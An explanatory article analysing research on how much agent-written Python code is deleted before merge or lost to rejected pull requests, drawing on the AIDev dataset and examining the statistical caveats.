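# Deletion of Agent-Written Code Before Merge in Open-Source Pull Requests

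## What happens to an agent's code between the opening of a pull request and the merge?

Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write and test changes to software and can submit them with little human input. On GitHub, they submit changes by opening a pull request, a proposed set of edits that a project's maintainers can review, have revised, merge or close. Merging adds the changes to the project's target branch, usually the main one. The code can still change before the merge, and some of what the agent wrote may be gone by then. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) followed 12,343 Python methods that agents had proposed in pull requests that later merged, and found that 2.6% were missing at the merge.

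Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number, as EconoTimes reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the percentage is a minimum, because it covers only agents that GitHub could detect, and that it counts pull requests, not lines of code. GitHub's totals also generally include private projects, which outside researchers cannot see.

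### One pull request, step by step

In an invented example, a small open-source Python library reads tide gauge records. A user files an issue (a public request or bug report) asking for a way to save those records as a spreadsheet file. A maintainer assigns the issue to a coding agent. The agent creates a branch, a separate line of versions where it can work without changing the main code. The state of the project when the agent creates the branch is the **base** snapshot.

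The agent reads the existing files, edits some of them and records its work in commits. A commit is a saved set of changes with an author, a time and a short message. Anyone can view it as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions that marks added and removed lines. In this example, the agent changes a few lines of an existing method, `load_station`, and adds six new methods. A method here means any named block of code that other code can call, including a Python function outside any class. Two of the six are tests, which run other code and check the result. Python tests are usually functions, so they count as methods too.

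The agent then opens the pull request with a title and a description of what it did. The code at that point is the **opening** snapshot.

Automated checks run next. GitHub's own service, GitHub Actions, builds the project and runs its tests, and many projects also check formatting or licence notices. In the invented case, one test fails because a station with a comma in its name breaks the spreadsheet file. Meanwhile, a maintainer reads the diff and leaves three line comments, saying that the method that writes out times ignores time zones, that the name `write_rows` is too vague, and that `check_station` can be deleted because it repeats a check that `load_station` already makes.

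The agent responds with more commits. It corrects the time zones and adds a small method, `quote_field`, to handle the comma. It renames `write_rows`, which is a refactoring, a change to how code is named or arranged that does not change its behaviour. It removes `check_station` and its test. The checks pass, the maintainer approves, and the pull request merges. The code that enters the target branch is the **merge** snapshot.

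The sequence is modelled on a real pull request reproduced in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), in which GitHub Copilot took on an issue, wrote a patch, received a reviewer's comment and addressed it in a follow-up commit. *AIDev* also reports that some agents could not yet respond to review comments. With those agents, a person has to make the revision or do without it.

| Method | At base | At opening | At merge | Status in a count of deletions |
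|---|---|---|---|---|
| `load_station` | present | present, edited | present | not counted, since the agent did not add it |
| `to_csv` | absent | present | present, unchanged | surviving |
| `format_time` | absent | present | present, rewritten | surviving |
| `write_rows` | absent | present | present under a new name | surviving |
| `check_station` | absent | present | absent | deleted |
| `test_to_csv` | absent | present | present, unchanged | surviving |
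| `test_check_station` | absent | present | absent | deleted |
| `quote_field` | absent | absent | present | not counted, since it came after the opening |

The count therefore includes six methods, two of which were deleted. One comment about a redundant check led to both deletions, because the test had no purpose once the code it tested was gone. The number of deleted methods can therefore exceed the number of decisions to delete code.

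Watanabe and colleagues compare snapshots of the code at the base, the opening of the pull request and the merge. They count a method as added if it is in the opening snapshot but not the base, and as deleted if it is in the opening snapshot but not the merge. They identify a method by its file, class and name, so a rename would look like one deletion and one addition. To catch renames and moves, they run a refactoring detector over the commits between the snapshots.

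The comparison starts when the pull request opens, so it misses any code the agent wrote and discarded earlier. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that in 2025 developers using OpenAI's Codex started a task and reviewed the result before the pull request opened, while those using Copilot's coding agent assigned an issue and reviewed what came back. Code that a Codex user rejects in that early review never reaches the opening snapshot, so no study of pull requests can count it. The opening snapshot is therefore probably somewhat more filtered for Codex than for an agent that opens its pull requests unaided.

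The record of deleted code can also be lost at the merge if a project "squashes" the pull request, which combines all its commits into one. The main branch then holds no trace that `check_station` ever existed. Anyone looking for deleted methods has to search the pull request's own commits, and a dataset without those commits can't be used to find them.

### Four fates of a proposed method

A method in the opening snapshot can merge exactly as the agent wrote it, like `to_csv`. This is probably the most common outcome by a wide margin, because so many agent pull requests never change. Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared 31,268 closed agent pull requests with 6,135 closed human ones in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*. The median agent pull request had one commit and touched three files and 90 lines, while the median human one had two commits. A pull request with only one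 commit has the same opening and merge snapshots, unless somebody rewrote that commit in place.

An agent's code can also be edited before it merges, as `format_time` and the renamed `write_rows` were. The usual measure counts a method as surviving if researchers can still trace it at the merge, whatever has happened to its contents. If a reviewer replaced every line of a method but kept its name and place, it would still count as surviving, so a low deletion rate doesn't rule out a good deal of rewriting.

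`check_station` was deleted before the merge. Most such cases are clear, but inlining is harder to classify. When developers inline a method, they copy its body into the code that calls it and remove the method itself. Watanabe and colleagues exempt only renames and moves from their count of deletions, so under their rule an inlined method counts as deleted even though its code survives.

The remaining possibility is that the maintainers close the pull request without merging it. All six methods are then lost, including the ones nobody objected to. This is common. Of the closed agent pull requests that Pham and Ghaleb examined, 76.8% had merged and nearly a quarter had not. The 2.6% includes none of this loss because Watanabe and colleagues kept only merged pull requests. The rejection and deletion percentages have different denominators, so they can't be meaningfully added.

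Pham and Ghaleb started with 33,596 pull requests. The outcome of 2,328 of these was still undecided, as they had no closing date at the time of the data.

### AIDev, the dataset behind the figures

Watanabe and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Pham and Ghaleb all drew their pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset. Li and Zhang (2025) presented its first version in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, with over 456,000 agent pull requests. The later version that Li and colleagues describe contains 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history) and 72,189 developers. Collection stopped on 1 August 2025.

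For most of these pull requests, AIDev records only the title, the description, the agent, the dates and whether the pull request merged, which is too little to rebuild the three snapshots. It has more detail for a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Stars are GitHub users' bookmarks, and their number is a rough guide to how well known a project is. For this subset, the dataset includes 88,576 commits, file-by-file diffs, review verdicts, and 19,450 comments that reviewers attached to particular lines. That is fewer than one such comment per pull request, so the tide-gauge case, with three, had more scrutiny than average. It was also unusual in having a linked issue. The subset has only 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so at most about 15% of its pull requests have a recorded issue behind them.

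The curated subset is 3.6% of the full dataset and leans towards established projects. Its agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from five agents, in very unequal numbers. The full-dataset counts below come from Rahman and colleagues, and the subset counts come from Pham and Ghaleb.

| Agent | Full dataset | Share | Curated subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 87.3% | 21,799 | 64.9% |
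| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 5.4% | 4,970 | 14.8% |
| Devin | 29,744 | 3.2% | 4,827 | 14.4% |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 3.5% | 1,541 | 4.6% |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 0.6% | 459 | 1.4% |

Codex wrote so many of the pull requests in the full dataset that an average over all of them is close to the average for Codex alone. The subset, which covers projects with more than 100 stars, is better balanced because fewer than 3% of Codex's pull requests went to such projects, compared with 16% of Devin's. Codex still accounts for almost two thirds of the subset, and Claude Code's 459 pull requests are a small sample for drawing any conclusions about that agent.

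Claude Code had the fewest pull requests of any agent in AIDev but now has the most. According to Amplifying's running tracker, *Agent Trends*, 19.8% of all public pull requests carried a Claude mark on 31 October 2026, and in late October Claude Code was opening several times as many as Codex. AIDev's rates describe the agents of late 2024 to mid-2025 and are unlikely to all apply to current ones.

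### Who wrote the code in an agent pull request?

AIDev attributes a pull request to an agent using the traces that agents leave. Codex, Copilot and Cursor create branches whose names begin with `codex/`, `copilot/` and `cursor/`. Devin and Copilot open pull requests from their own accounts. Claude Code adds a line to the pull request description that names Claude as co-author. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev also uses labels that agent platforms attach and data stored with the commits.

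All of these signals apply to the pull request as a whole, so they show that an agent took part but not who wrote a given line. A developer can push commits to a branch that an agent started, and the pull request will still count as the agent's. The dataset can also miss agent-written code if someone submits it from an ordinary branch with no co-author line.

Rahman and colleagues checked how accurate the attribution was. They drew a random sample of 325 pull requests, in proportion to each agent's share, from 2,092 merged agent pull requests in established projects with a licence, a release or tag, and at least two contributors. One author read the commits in each pull request and decided who had made the substantive changes, ignoring trivial ones such as whitespace. A second person independently labelled 100 of the pull requests, and the two sets of labels agreed closely (Cohen's kappa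 of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The agent made every substantive change in 218 of the pull requests (67.1%). In another 71 (21.8%), the agent and a person both made substantive changes, which means the agent contributed substantively to 88.9% of the sample. People made all the substantive changes in 20 pull requests (6.2%), and the history of the remaining 16 was unclear.

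That is good enough for comparing large groups, but it is weaker support for claims about individual methods. In about one in five agent pull requests, a person wrote some of the code, and the labels do not record whether they did so before or after the pull request was opened. If it was before, a method that looks like deleted agent code may have been written and then removed by a developer. The problem also varies by agent. Among the audited pull requests in Rahman and colleagues' main analysis, the agent had made substantive changes in 98.4% of Devin's 64 and in 82.8% of the 157 from the other four agents.

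## How often are methods written by agents deleted before merge?

In pull requests that are eventually merged, methods written by agents are not often deleted beforehand. Watanabe and colleagues found that 323 of 12,343 such methods (2.6%) were deleted. All 323 were in the 397 pull requests that changed between opening and merge, where the rate was 9.9%. Both figures describe Python code that agents submitted between December 2024 and July 2025.

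### Finding the methods

Watanabe and colleagues started from AIDev's curated subset and used its attributions to agents unchanged. They kept only pull requests that changed Python code, because the refactoring detector they planned to use works only on Python. They also kept only merged pull requests, reasoning that a merge shows whether the project ultimately needed a method. That left 1,664 pull requests from 197 projects, about 5% of the subset.

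For each pull request, the researchers parsed the changed Python files at the base, opening and merge snapshots. Parsing turns source text into a syntax tree, in which a file contains classes, a class contains functions and a function contains statements. Because the tree labels each function definition, a program can list them all regardless of formatting or comments. The researchers collected functions defined inside classes, at the top level of a file, and inside other functions.

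Watanabe and colleagues matched methods across the snapshots by file path, class name and method name. Two methods can share all three. In Python, a class can use one name for both the method that reads a value and the method that sets it, and a file can hold several nested helpers called `wrapper`. Watanabe and colleagues kept only unique methods, so such a group presumably counts as one method, and a deletion from it would not be counted while another member remained. This probably affects few methods.

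### Telling a deletion from a rename

Watanabe and colleagues used ActRef to keep renames and moves out of the count. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the program to detect 15 kinds of refactoring in Python.

ActRef pairs up a project's files from before and after a commit, builds their syntax trees and lists the edits that would turn the old tree into the new one. An edit can insert, delete or move a piece of code, or update its value. ActRef then checks the edits against a set of rules. For example, an update to the part of the tree that holds a method's name fits the rule for a renamed method. If an insertion or deletion has no match within its own file, ActRef compares it with those in other files, since a block missing from one file may have moved to another.

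In an invented example from the same tide gauge library, an agent opens a pull request that adds four functions to `units.py`. Three more commits follow before the merge. The first renames `fix_datum` to `shift_datum`, the second moves `parse_unit` to a new file, `parsing.py`, and the third removes `guess_unit`.

| Key at opening | Key at merge | Comparing keys alone | With ActRef |
|---|---|---|---|
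| `units.py`, `to_metres` | `units.py`, `to_metres` | surviving | surviving |
| `units.py`, `fix_datum` | `units.py`, `shift_datum` | deleted | surviving (renamed) |
| `units.py`, `parse_unit` | `parsing.py`, `parse_unit` | deleted | surviving (moved) |
| `units.py`, `guess_unit` | none | deleted | deleted |

Comparing keys alone gives a deletion rate of 75%. With the rename and the move accounted for, it is 25%.

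Watanabe and colleagues ran ActRef on every adjacent pair of revisions instead of comparing the opening revision directly with the merged one. Suppose that a later commit also renamed `parse_unit` to `read_unit` and changed half of its body. The file, the name and much of the code would then differ between opening and merge, leaving little to connect the two versions. Each change is easier to recognise one commit at a time. But if ActRef misses a single step, it loses track of the method, which then looks deleted.

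They ran the same procedure between the base and the opening of the pull request, because otherwise an old method that the agent had only renamed would have looked new.

### One count, two rates

The deletions look rare or fairly common depending on which pull requests go into the denominator.

| Merged Python pull requests | Number | Methods added by the opening | Deleted by the merge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
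| All | 1,664 | 12,343 | 323 | 2.6% |
| Revised after opening | 397 | 3,257 | 323 | 9.9% |
| Not revised | 1,267 | 9,086 | 0 | 0% |

The last row is the first row minus the second. It must be zero because the code in an unrevised pull request doesn't change between opening and merge. The revised pull requests contain 26.4% of the methods, and 26.4% of 9.9% is 2.6%, so the two rates are consistent.

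The 2.6% figure is the chance that a method picked at random from all merged agent pull requests was deleted before the merge. It is the better guide for a maintainer who has just received an agent's pull request and expects to merge it, since nobody knows yet whether it will need changes. The 9.9% figure applies once someone has started revising, and it is also more useful for a project that revises nearly everything it receives. Such a project would probably see an overall rate closer to 10% than to 3%, if its agent code resembles the code in the sample.

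Overall, maintainers merged about five agent pull requests for every method deleted before merge. Watanabe and colleagues write in their abstract that "a notable portion of AI-generated code" is deleted during review. This is a fair description of some revised pull requests, but not of the whole sample.

Not all of the 9,086 methods in unrevised pull requests were examined and approved. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 39.7% of agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset drew a review or comment from an account other than their author's, and 24.2% had a formal review. Those shares cover the whole subset, including other languages and pull requests that never merged, so they may differ for the 1,664 pull requests. Still, many of the unrevised pull requests probably merged without any comment. Some maintainers will have read the code and been satisfied, but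 others may not have read it.

### A misleading phrase in the conclusion

In their conclusion, Watanabe and colleagues write that the 9.9% applies "in environments where method deletion occurs". This conflicts with their results, where the rate covers pull requests that were revised. A revision can fix a typo or add a test without deleting any methods.

The 323 deletions occurred in at most 323 pull requests, so at least 74 of the 397 revised pull requests lost no methods. Excluding those pull requests from the denominator raises the deletion rate, unless they added no methods.

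Watanabe and colleagues do not report how many pull requests contained a deletion, so the deletion rate among those pull requests is unknown. It could be far above 9.9%. For example, it would be about 26% if all the deletions were in 150 pull requests of average size. Earlier in the paper, the summary of this result correctly refers to pull requests that require revisions.

The paper makes a similar mistake when it describes the deletion of whole files. It gives 1.0% and 1.6% as shares "among the deleted methods", but these are shares of all 12,343 methods. The 1.0% were deleted along with their files, and the 1.6% were deleted individually. Among revised pull requests, the corresponding figures are 3.9% and 6.0%. The percentages imply that roughly 127 methods were deleted with their files and 196 individually. So nearly two fifths of the deletions were a by-product of removing a file, and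 these may have come from a small number of decisions.

The paper also reports that 75.6% of pull requests had no revisions, but 397 revised pull requests out of 1,664 would leave 76.1% unrevised. The difference is about nine pull requests, too few to matter here.

### How far could ActRef's mistakes shift the rate?

Watanabe and colleagues cite a precision of 78% (the share of reported refactorings that are real) and a recall of 91% (the share of real refactorings that are found) for ActRef. A missed rename inflates the count of deletions because the surviving method looks deleted. The count can also be too low if ActRef reports a rename that never happened and links a deleted method to an unrelated new one, since the deleted method then appears to have survived.

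The 78% and 91% are totals over five kinds of refactoring, and ActRef is much better at some of them than at others. Wang and colleagues give these results:

| Refactoring | Cases in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed method | 432 | 90% | 98% |
| Moved method | 276 | 79% | 84% |
| Renamed class | 207 | 97% | 95% |
| Extracted method (part of a method becomes a new one) | 167 | 56% | 84% |
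| Inlined method | 38 | 34% | 79% |

Renames and moves matter most for the deletion count. ActRef detects renamed methods very well but misses about one moved method in six. It found all 258 moved files in the test with no false positives, so few of the whole-file deletions are likely to be files that were just moved to another folder.

Suppose the revised pull requests contained 100 real renames and 100 real moves. At the recall rates in the table, ActRef would miss 2 of the renames and 16 of the moves. Those 18 would be wrongly counted among the 323 deletions, and correcting for them alone would lower the deletion rate from 9.9% to 9.4%. ActRef would also report about 33 renames and moves that never happened. If each of these hid a deletion, correcting for them alone would raise the rate from 9.9% to 10.9%. Correcting for both kinds of error would give a rate of about 10.4%.

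In this made-up case, ActRef's errors shift the result by a percentage point or less. The real effect depends on how many methods people renamed and moved, which Watanabe and colleagues don't report. If moves were much more common than deletions, the effect could be larger.

Inlined methods should count as deleted under the study's rule, but Wang and colleagues found that ActRef sometimes misclassifies an inlined method as a renamed one when the two have similar names and structures. The study would then count the method as surviving.

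ActRef also probably does somewhat worse in practice than in its test. The test used 500 commits from 136 open-source Python projects, all taken from datasets built with the help of earlier detection tools. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this favours simple refactorings, which the earlier tools could find. They then enlarged the dataset by running ActRef, an older tool called PyRef and two language models on the same commits, and checked by hand the results on which the sources disagreed. The final set has 1,914 refactorings, but it leaves out any that all of these tools and the original datasets missed, so ActRef's true recall is probably lower than the measured one.

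The alternatives were worse, however. PyRef detected only 38% of the moved methods and 68% of the renamed ones. If Watanabe and colleagues had used it, they would have counted most moves as deletions.

### How precise is 9.9%?

The 3,257 methods are not independent cases, because methods in the same pull request share a task and an agent, usually a reviewer, and often a file. When a maintainer drops a file with ten methods, all ten count as deletions, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Treating the methods as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 10.9% around the 9.9% deletion rate, which is probably too narrow.

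Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who share a doctor. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that ignoring such groups generally makes confidence intervals too narrow. In the extreme case where everyone in a group is identical, measuring a second person adds no information.

The usual correction is the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for groups of equal size:

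**design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)**

Here *m* is the number of members in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike they are. If ρ is 0, knowing whether one method in a pull request survived doesn't help predict whether the others did. If ρ is 1, either all the methods in a pull request survive or all are deleted. Dividing the number of methods by the design effect gives the number of independent methods that would provide the same information. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

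The revised pull requests added an average of 8.2 methods each. Nobody has published the intraclass correlation, ρ, for deleted methods, so its value here is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that values vary widely but mostly lie between 0 and 0.20. If ρ is 0.20, the design effect is 1 + 0.20 × 7.2, or 2.44. The 3,257 methods are then equivalent to about 1,335 independent ones, and the interval is 8.3% to 11.5%.

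That range is probably still too narrow, because many pull requests add one or two methods and a few add dozens. A single pull request that lost 40 methods would account for 1.2 of the 9.9 percentage points. The educational guide recommends using the average group size only when groups are similar in size, and suggests the size of the largest group as a cautious alternative.

A less drastic option is to calculate the size of the pull request that the average *method* belongs to. This is larger than the average pull request because large pull requests contain more of the methods. It equals the mean size multiplied by 1 + (standard deviation / mean)². If the standard deviation were twice the mean, for example, the result would be 8.2 × (1 + 4), or 41 methods.

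| Assumption | *m* | ρ | Design effect | 95% interval around 9.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All methods independent | n/a | 0 | 1 | 8.9% to 10.9% |
| Pull requests of equal size | 8.2 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 8.3% to 11.5% |
| Very unequal pull requests | 41 | 0.20 | 9 | 6.8% to 13.0% |
| Very unequal, with strongly linked fates | 41 | 0.50 | 21 | 5.2% to 14.6% |

Only the average of 8.2 comes from the study. The other inputs are illustrative, and replacing them with real values would require the data on individual methods. A ρ of 0.50 would be unusually high in classroom data, but it is conceivable for code because nearly two fifths of the deletions came from removing files.

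Pull requests are also grouped within projects, which have their own reviewers and habits. This could widen the interval further, especially if a few projects supply much of the sample. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew a pool of 19,403 pull requests from AIDev's curated subset, and a single project supplied 39.3% of them. The two largest projects supplied 57.5%, while 474 of the 1,164 projects contributed one pull request each. Watanabe and colleagues selected their sample differently and do not report how many pull requests came from each of the 197 projects, so their sample may be more balanced.

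*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared how soon people changed merged lines written by Devin and by humans. Treating every line as independent gave a standard error of 0.008, while grouping lines by project gave 0.38, so the intervals from the first approach were about 50 times too narrow. The problem should be much milder for methods, because a project has far fewer methods than lines and one commit rarely touches thousands of them. But it is still a good reason not to put weight on small differences between deletion rates.

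The 9.9% is better read as about a tenth, because under the table's assumptions the rate among revised pull requests could plausibly be 6% or 13%.

### Is that a lot?

The study has no human pull requests to compare with, so it can't show whether agents have more of their methods deleted before merge than people do. People also write helper functions that a reviewer then asks them to remove. A proper comparison would require running the same procedure on human pull requests from the same projects and period. Researchers could do at least a rough version with the human pull requests that Pham and Ghaleb studied. Pham and Ghaleb's comparison of how agent and human symbols (named pieces of code) disappear in TypeScript, Python and Go is the closest existing evidence, but it measures something else.

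Comparing agent code with human code would also require both rates. Human pull requests typically have more commits than agent ones, which suggests that people revise their own pull requests more often, although some of those commits will predate the pull request. If that's right, human code could have a higher overall deletion rate than agent code even if the rates among revised pull requests were identical. Someone who saw only the overall rates might conclude that agents had written better code, when their code had only been revised less often.

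Keeping only merged pull requests may also have lowered the deletion rate. In Pham and Ghaleb's statistical model, each additional commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging. Pull requests with many rounds of changes, where a method had the most chances to be deleted, are therefore probably underrepresented among the 1,664. The size of this effect is unclear.

Watanabe and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to languages such as Java or C++. They also don't break down the deletions by agent. If the rate differs between agents such as Codex and Devin, the overall rate depends on how many pull requests each agent contributed.

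Nobody appears to have repeated the count in another language or with newer agents, so for now the only measurement is from agents that were current in the first half of 2025. The study was published in April 2026 at a conference on mining software repositories, as part of a challenge that drew dozens of papers on coding agents. The conference page, *What to Cut Predicting Unnecessary Methods in Agentic Code Generation* (2026), lists the other entries. Judging by their titles, none repeats the count of deleted methods, though several cover related subjects, such as code that projects reverted after merging it.

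### What the count can't see

Some methods are both added and deleted between the opening and the merge. For example, an agent might add `load_cache` after a reviewer asks for faster loading, and the maintainers might then decide that they don't want a cache. Somebody had to read `load_cache` and reject it, but it is in neither snapshot, so it is missing from both the 323 and the 12,343. Long reviews probably produce the most such cases.

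The count also leaves out cuts inside a surviving method, settings, constants and loose statements outside any function, and code in other languages, even in the same pull request. A count of deleted lines could easily give a higher rate than 2.6%, but nobody has made one for these pull requests.

The biggest omission is probably code that never reached a pull request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 working sessions from developers who agreed to log their use of coding agents in public repositories. The logs link each agent's code to the code the developer committed, line by line. Of the agents' code, 59.4% ended up in a commit. Users discarded 29.8%, and the agent or the user overwrote the rest.

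The share was somewhat higher, at 65.0%, in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues say this may be because the agent's code suited the task better or because the user checked it less carefully.

These sessions, which run to September 2026, are also more recent than anything in AIDev. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The developers were early adopters who chose to share their logs, so other developers may work differently.

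The 40.6% of lines that never reached a commit can't be compared directly with the 2.6% of methods, because the units differ and the larger figure includes drafts that the agent replaced on its own initiative. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that most deletion happens while a developer is still working with the agent, before the pull request opens.

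## How much agent code is lost because the whole pull request is rejected?

After a pull request opens, rejection removes far more agent code than the deletion of individual methods does. Of every 100 methods agents propose, about 23 are lost because the pull request closes without a merge, and only about two more because somebody deletes them while the pull request is open. The estimate depends on the merge rate, which varies a lot between agents and projects, and on how much code the rejected pull requests contain.

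### Merge rates for agents and people

Human pull requests were merged more often than agent ones in all three comparisons below. Pham and Ghaleb used AIDev's curated subset. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Miku Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched pull requests made with Claude Code to others by the same people in the same projects. (Kan Watanabe, who led *What to Cut?*, is a different researcher.) *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) covers only changes meant to improve performance, such as speed or memory use, but its data are much more recent.

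| Sample | Period of agent pull requests | Agent pull requests merged | Human pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDev's curated subset | December 2024 to July 2025 | 76.8% of 31,268 | 82.8% of 6,135 |
| Claude Code | February to April 2025 | 83.8% of 567 | 91.0% of 567 |
| Performance changes | December 2024 to June 2026 | 54.4% of 1,130 | 73.3% of 1,130 |

The six-point gap in AIDev probably understates the difference between human and agent merge rates. Peng and colleagues point out that AIDev's human pull requests come from projects with at least 500 stars, while its agent pull requests come from projects with at least 100. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues applied the 500-star threshold to agent pull requests as well in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). Of the 11,048 closed pull requests that remained, 61.3% had merged, more than 20 points below the human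 rate. Some of that drop reflects which agents people use in popular projects, so this comparison doesn't isolate the difference between agents and humans either.

The Claude Code comparison holds the author and the project constant, and a gap of seven points remains. But Miku Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 of their 743 agent pull requests because they couldn't find enough human ones to match. The people left in the sample had also contributed to the same project without the agent, so maintainers probably knew many of them. This may be why the merge rate was well above the 71.3% that *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports for Claude Code in AIDev.

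For the performance changes, Peng and colleagues took agents' and people's pull requests from the same set of projects and drew equal numbers from each week. They counted pull requests that were still open as unmerged, which lowers both rates, so their 54.4% isn't evidence that the rate fell from AIDev's 76.8%. The 19-point gap between agents and people is still large, and this is the only one of the three comparisons that includes agents from 2026.

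None of these samples matches the Python pull requests in which Kan Watanabe and colleagues counted deletions. The closest sample is in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which collected closed agent pull requests from Python projects with more than 100 stars, up to 20 November 2025. Of these 9,428 pull requests, 7,293 (77.4%) had merged, almost the same rate as for all languages in AIDev.

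### Why the rates differ by agent, task and project

The averages combine agents with very different rates. The AIDev column below comes from Nakashima and colleagues, and the Python column is calculated from the counts that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues report. Both columns leave out pull requests that were still open.

| Agent | AIDev's curated subset, to July 2025 | Python projects, to November 2025 |
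|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 75.8% |
| Devin | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 55.0% | 69.4% |

Codex dominates AIDev's curated subset, which has a merge rate of 76.8%. Without Codex, the rate would be about 58%. Codex's merge rate may be higher partly because its users review code before opening a pull request, and the code they discard then is never counted as a rejection.

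Devin and Copilot have nearly the same rejection rate in AIDev, but the comparison depends on what happens to inactive pull requests. Devin can close its own automatically, and Nakashima and colleagues attributed 32.1% of its rejections to inactivity, against 3.7% or less for each of the other agents. Copilot's tend to stay open, and about 22% of all its pull requests in the subset had no outcome yet, compared with 3% of Devin's. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) counted open pull requests as unmerged and found a much higher merge rate for Devin (53.8%) than for Copilot (43.0%).

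Merge rates also vary by task. Ehsani and colleagues found that 84% of agents' documentation changes had merged, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance changes. The pattern holds within single agents: 92% of Codex's documentation changes merged and 68% of its performance changes, compared with 61% and 27% of Copilot's. Reviewers can usually check a documentation change by reading it, but they need a measurement to check a claim that code runs faster. Agents and people also take on different tasks. In Pham and Ghaleb's sample, new features made up 42.8% of agent pull requests and 28.5% of human ones, while people did more build updates and routine maintenance.

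Projects differ in what they accept and from whom. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites 2014 research on 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's earlier dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. An agent's merge rate therefore depends partly on who submits its work. In the 500-star projects that Peralta and colleagues studied, after they removed pull requests without human comments, Codex's merge rate was 71.0% instead of 85.8%. Devin's 37.8% in Python comes from only 50 projects, so a few of them could account for much of the difference from its AIDev rate.

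### What happens to 100 proposed methods

To combine the merge rate and the deletion rate, suppose agents propose 100 methods in pull requests that have since closed.

1. At a merge rate of 76.8%, 23.2 of the methods are in rejected pull requests.
2. That leaves 76.8 methods in pull requests that merge. At the 2.6% deletion rate, 2.0 of them disappear before the merge.
3. The remaining 74.8 methods reach the target branch, although people may have edited them.

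Rejection therefore removes 11 to 12 times as many methods as deletion does. Even if people revised every merged pull request and the 9.9% rate applied to all of them, deletion would remove 7.6 methods, a third as many as rejection.

The biggest assumption is that rejected and merged pull requests add the same number of methods on average. Merge rates count pull requests, so they can't show how many methods each one contains. If *r* is the average number of methods in a rejected pull request divided by the average in a merged one, then:

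**share of methods lost to rejection = 0.232*r* / (0.232*r* + 0.768)**

| Size of rejected pull requests relative to merged ones (*r*) | Lost to rejection | Deleted before merge | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 2.3 | 84.6 |
| 1 | 23.2 | 2.0 | 74.8 |
| 1.5 | 31.2 | 1.8 | 67.0 |
| 2 | 37.7 | 1.6 | 60.7 |
| 3 | 47.5 | 1.4 | 51.1 |

Rejected pull requests are probably larger than merged ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which larger changes were less likely to merge for every agent studied. Ehsani and colleagues also found that unmerged agent pull requests tended to change more lines, with a Cliff's delta of 0.17. Ignoring ties, this means a randomly chosen unmerged pull request is larger than a randomly chosen merged one about 58.5% of the time. The difference is modest, and *r* can't be calculated from it because *r* depends on average sizes. A few enormous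 rejected pull requests could raise their average size a lot without changing Cliff's delta much.

Some rejected pull requests contain no code because the agent crashed before it committed anything, which lowers the average number of methods that rejected pull requests add. But rejection would remove fewer methods than deletion before merge only if rejected pull requests added, on average, less than a tenth as many methods as merged ones, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they do.

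The illustration also counts every method in a rejected pull request as lost, which overstates the loss. Ehsani and colleagues quote a maintainer who closed one pull request because another had gathered all the related changes, so the methods may well have been merged there. No study has traced how often rejected agent code is merged through another pull request.

The other assumptions matter less. The merge rate covers all languages and the deletion rate covers only Python, but using the Python merge rate of 77.4% would change the loss from rejected pull requests only slightly, from 23.2 methods to 22.6. The deletion rate could also differ in other languages, but it would have to be about 30% for deletion to remove as many methods as rejection does.

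### Why people reject agent pull requests

The 23 methods out of 100 may not have been bad code. Peralta and colleagues tested this by reading the comments, automated check results and commit histories of 353 rejected agent pull requests. Two people classified each pull request independently and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of about 0.90).

They found clear agent failure in 126 cases (35.7%), where checks or tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, such as the pull request duplicating another one, going inactive, or being only a test. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason. If the same proportions applied to the 23 methods in the illustration, clear agent failure would account for about eight, still four times the number deleted before merge.

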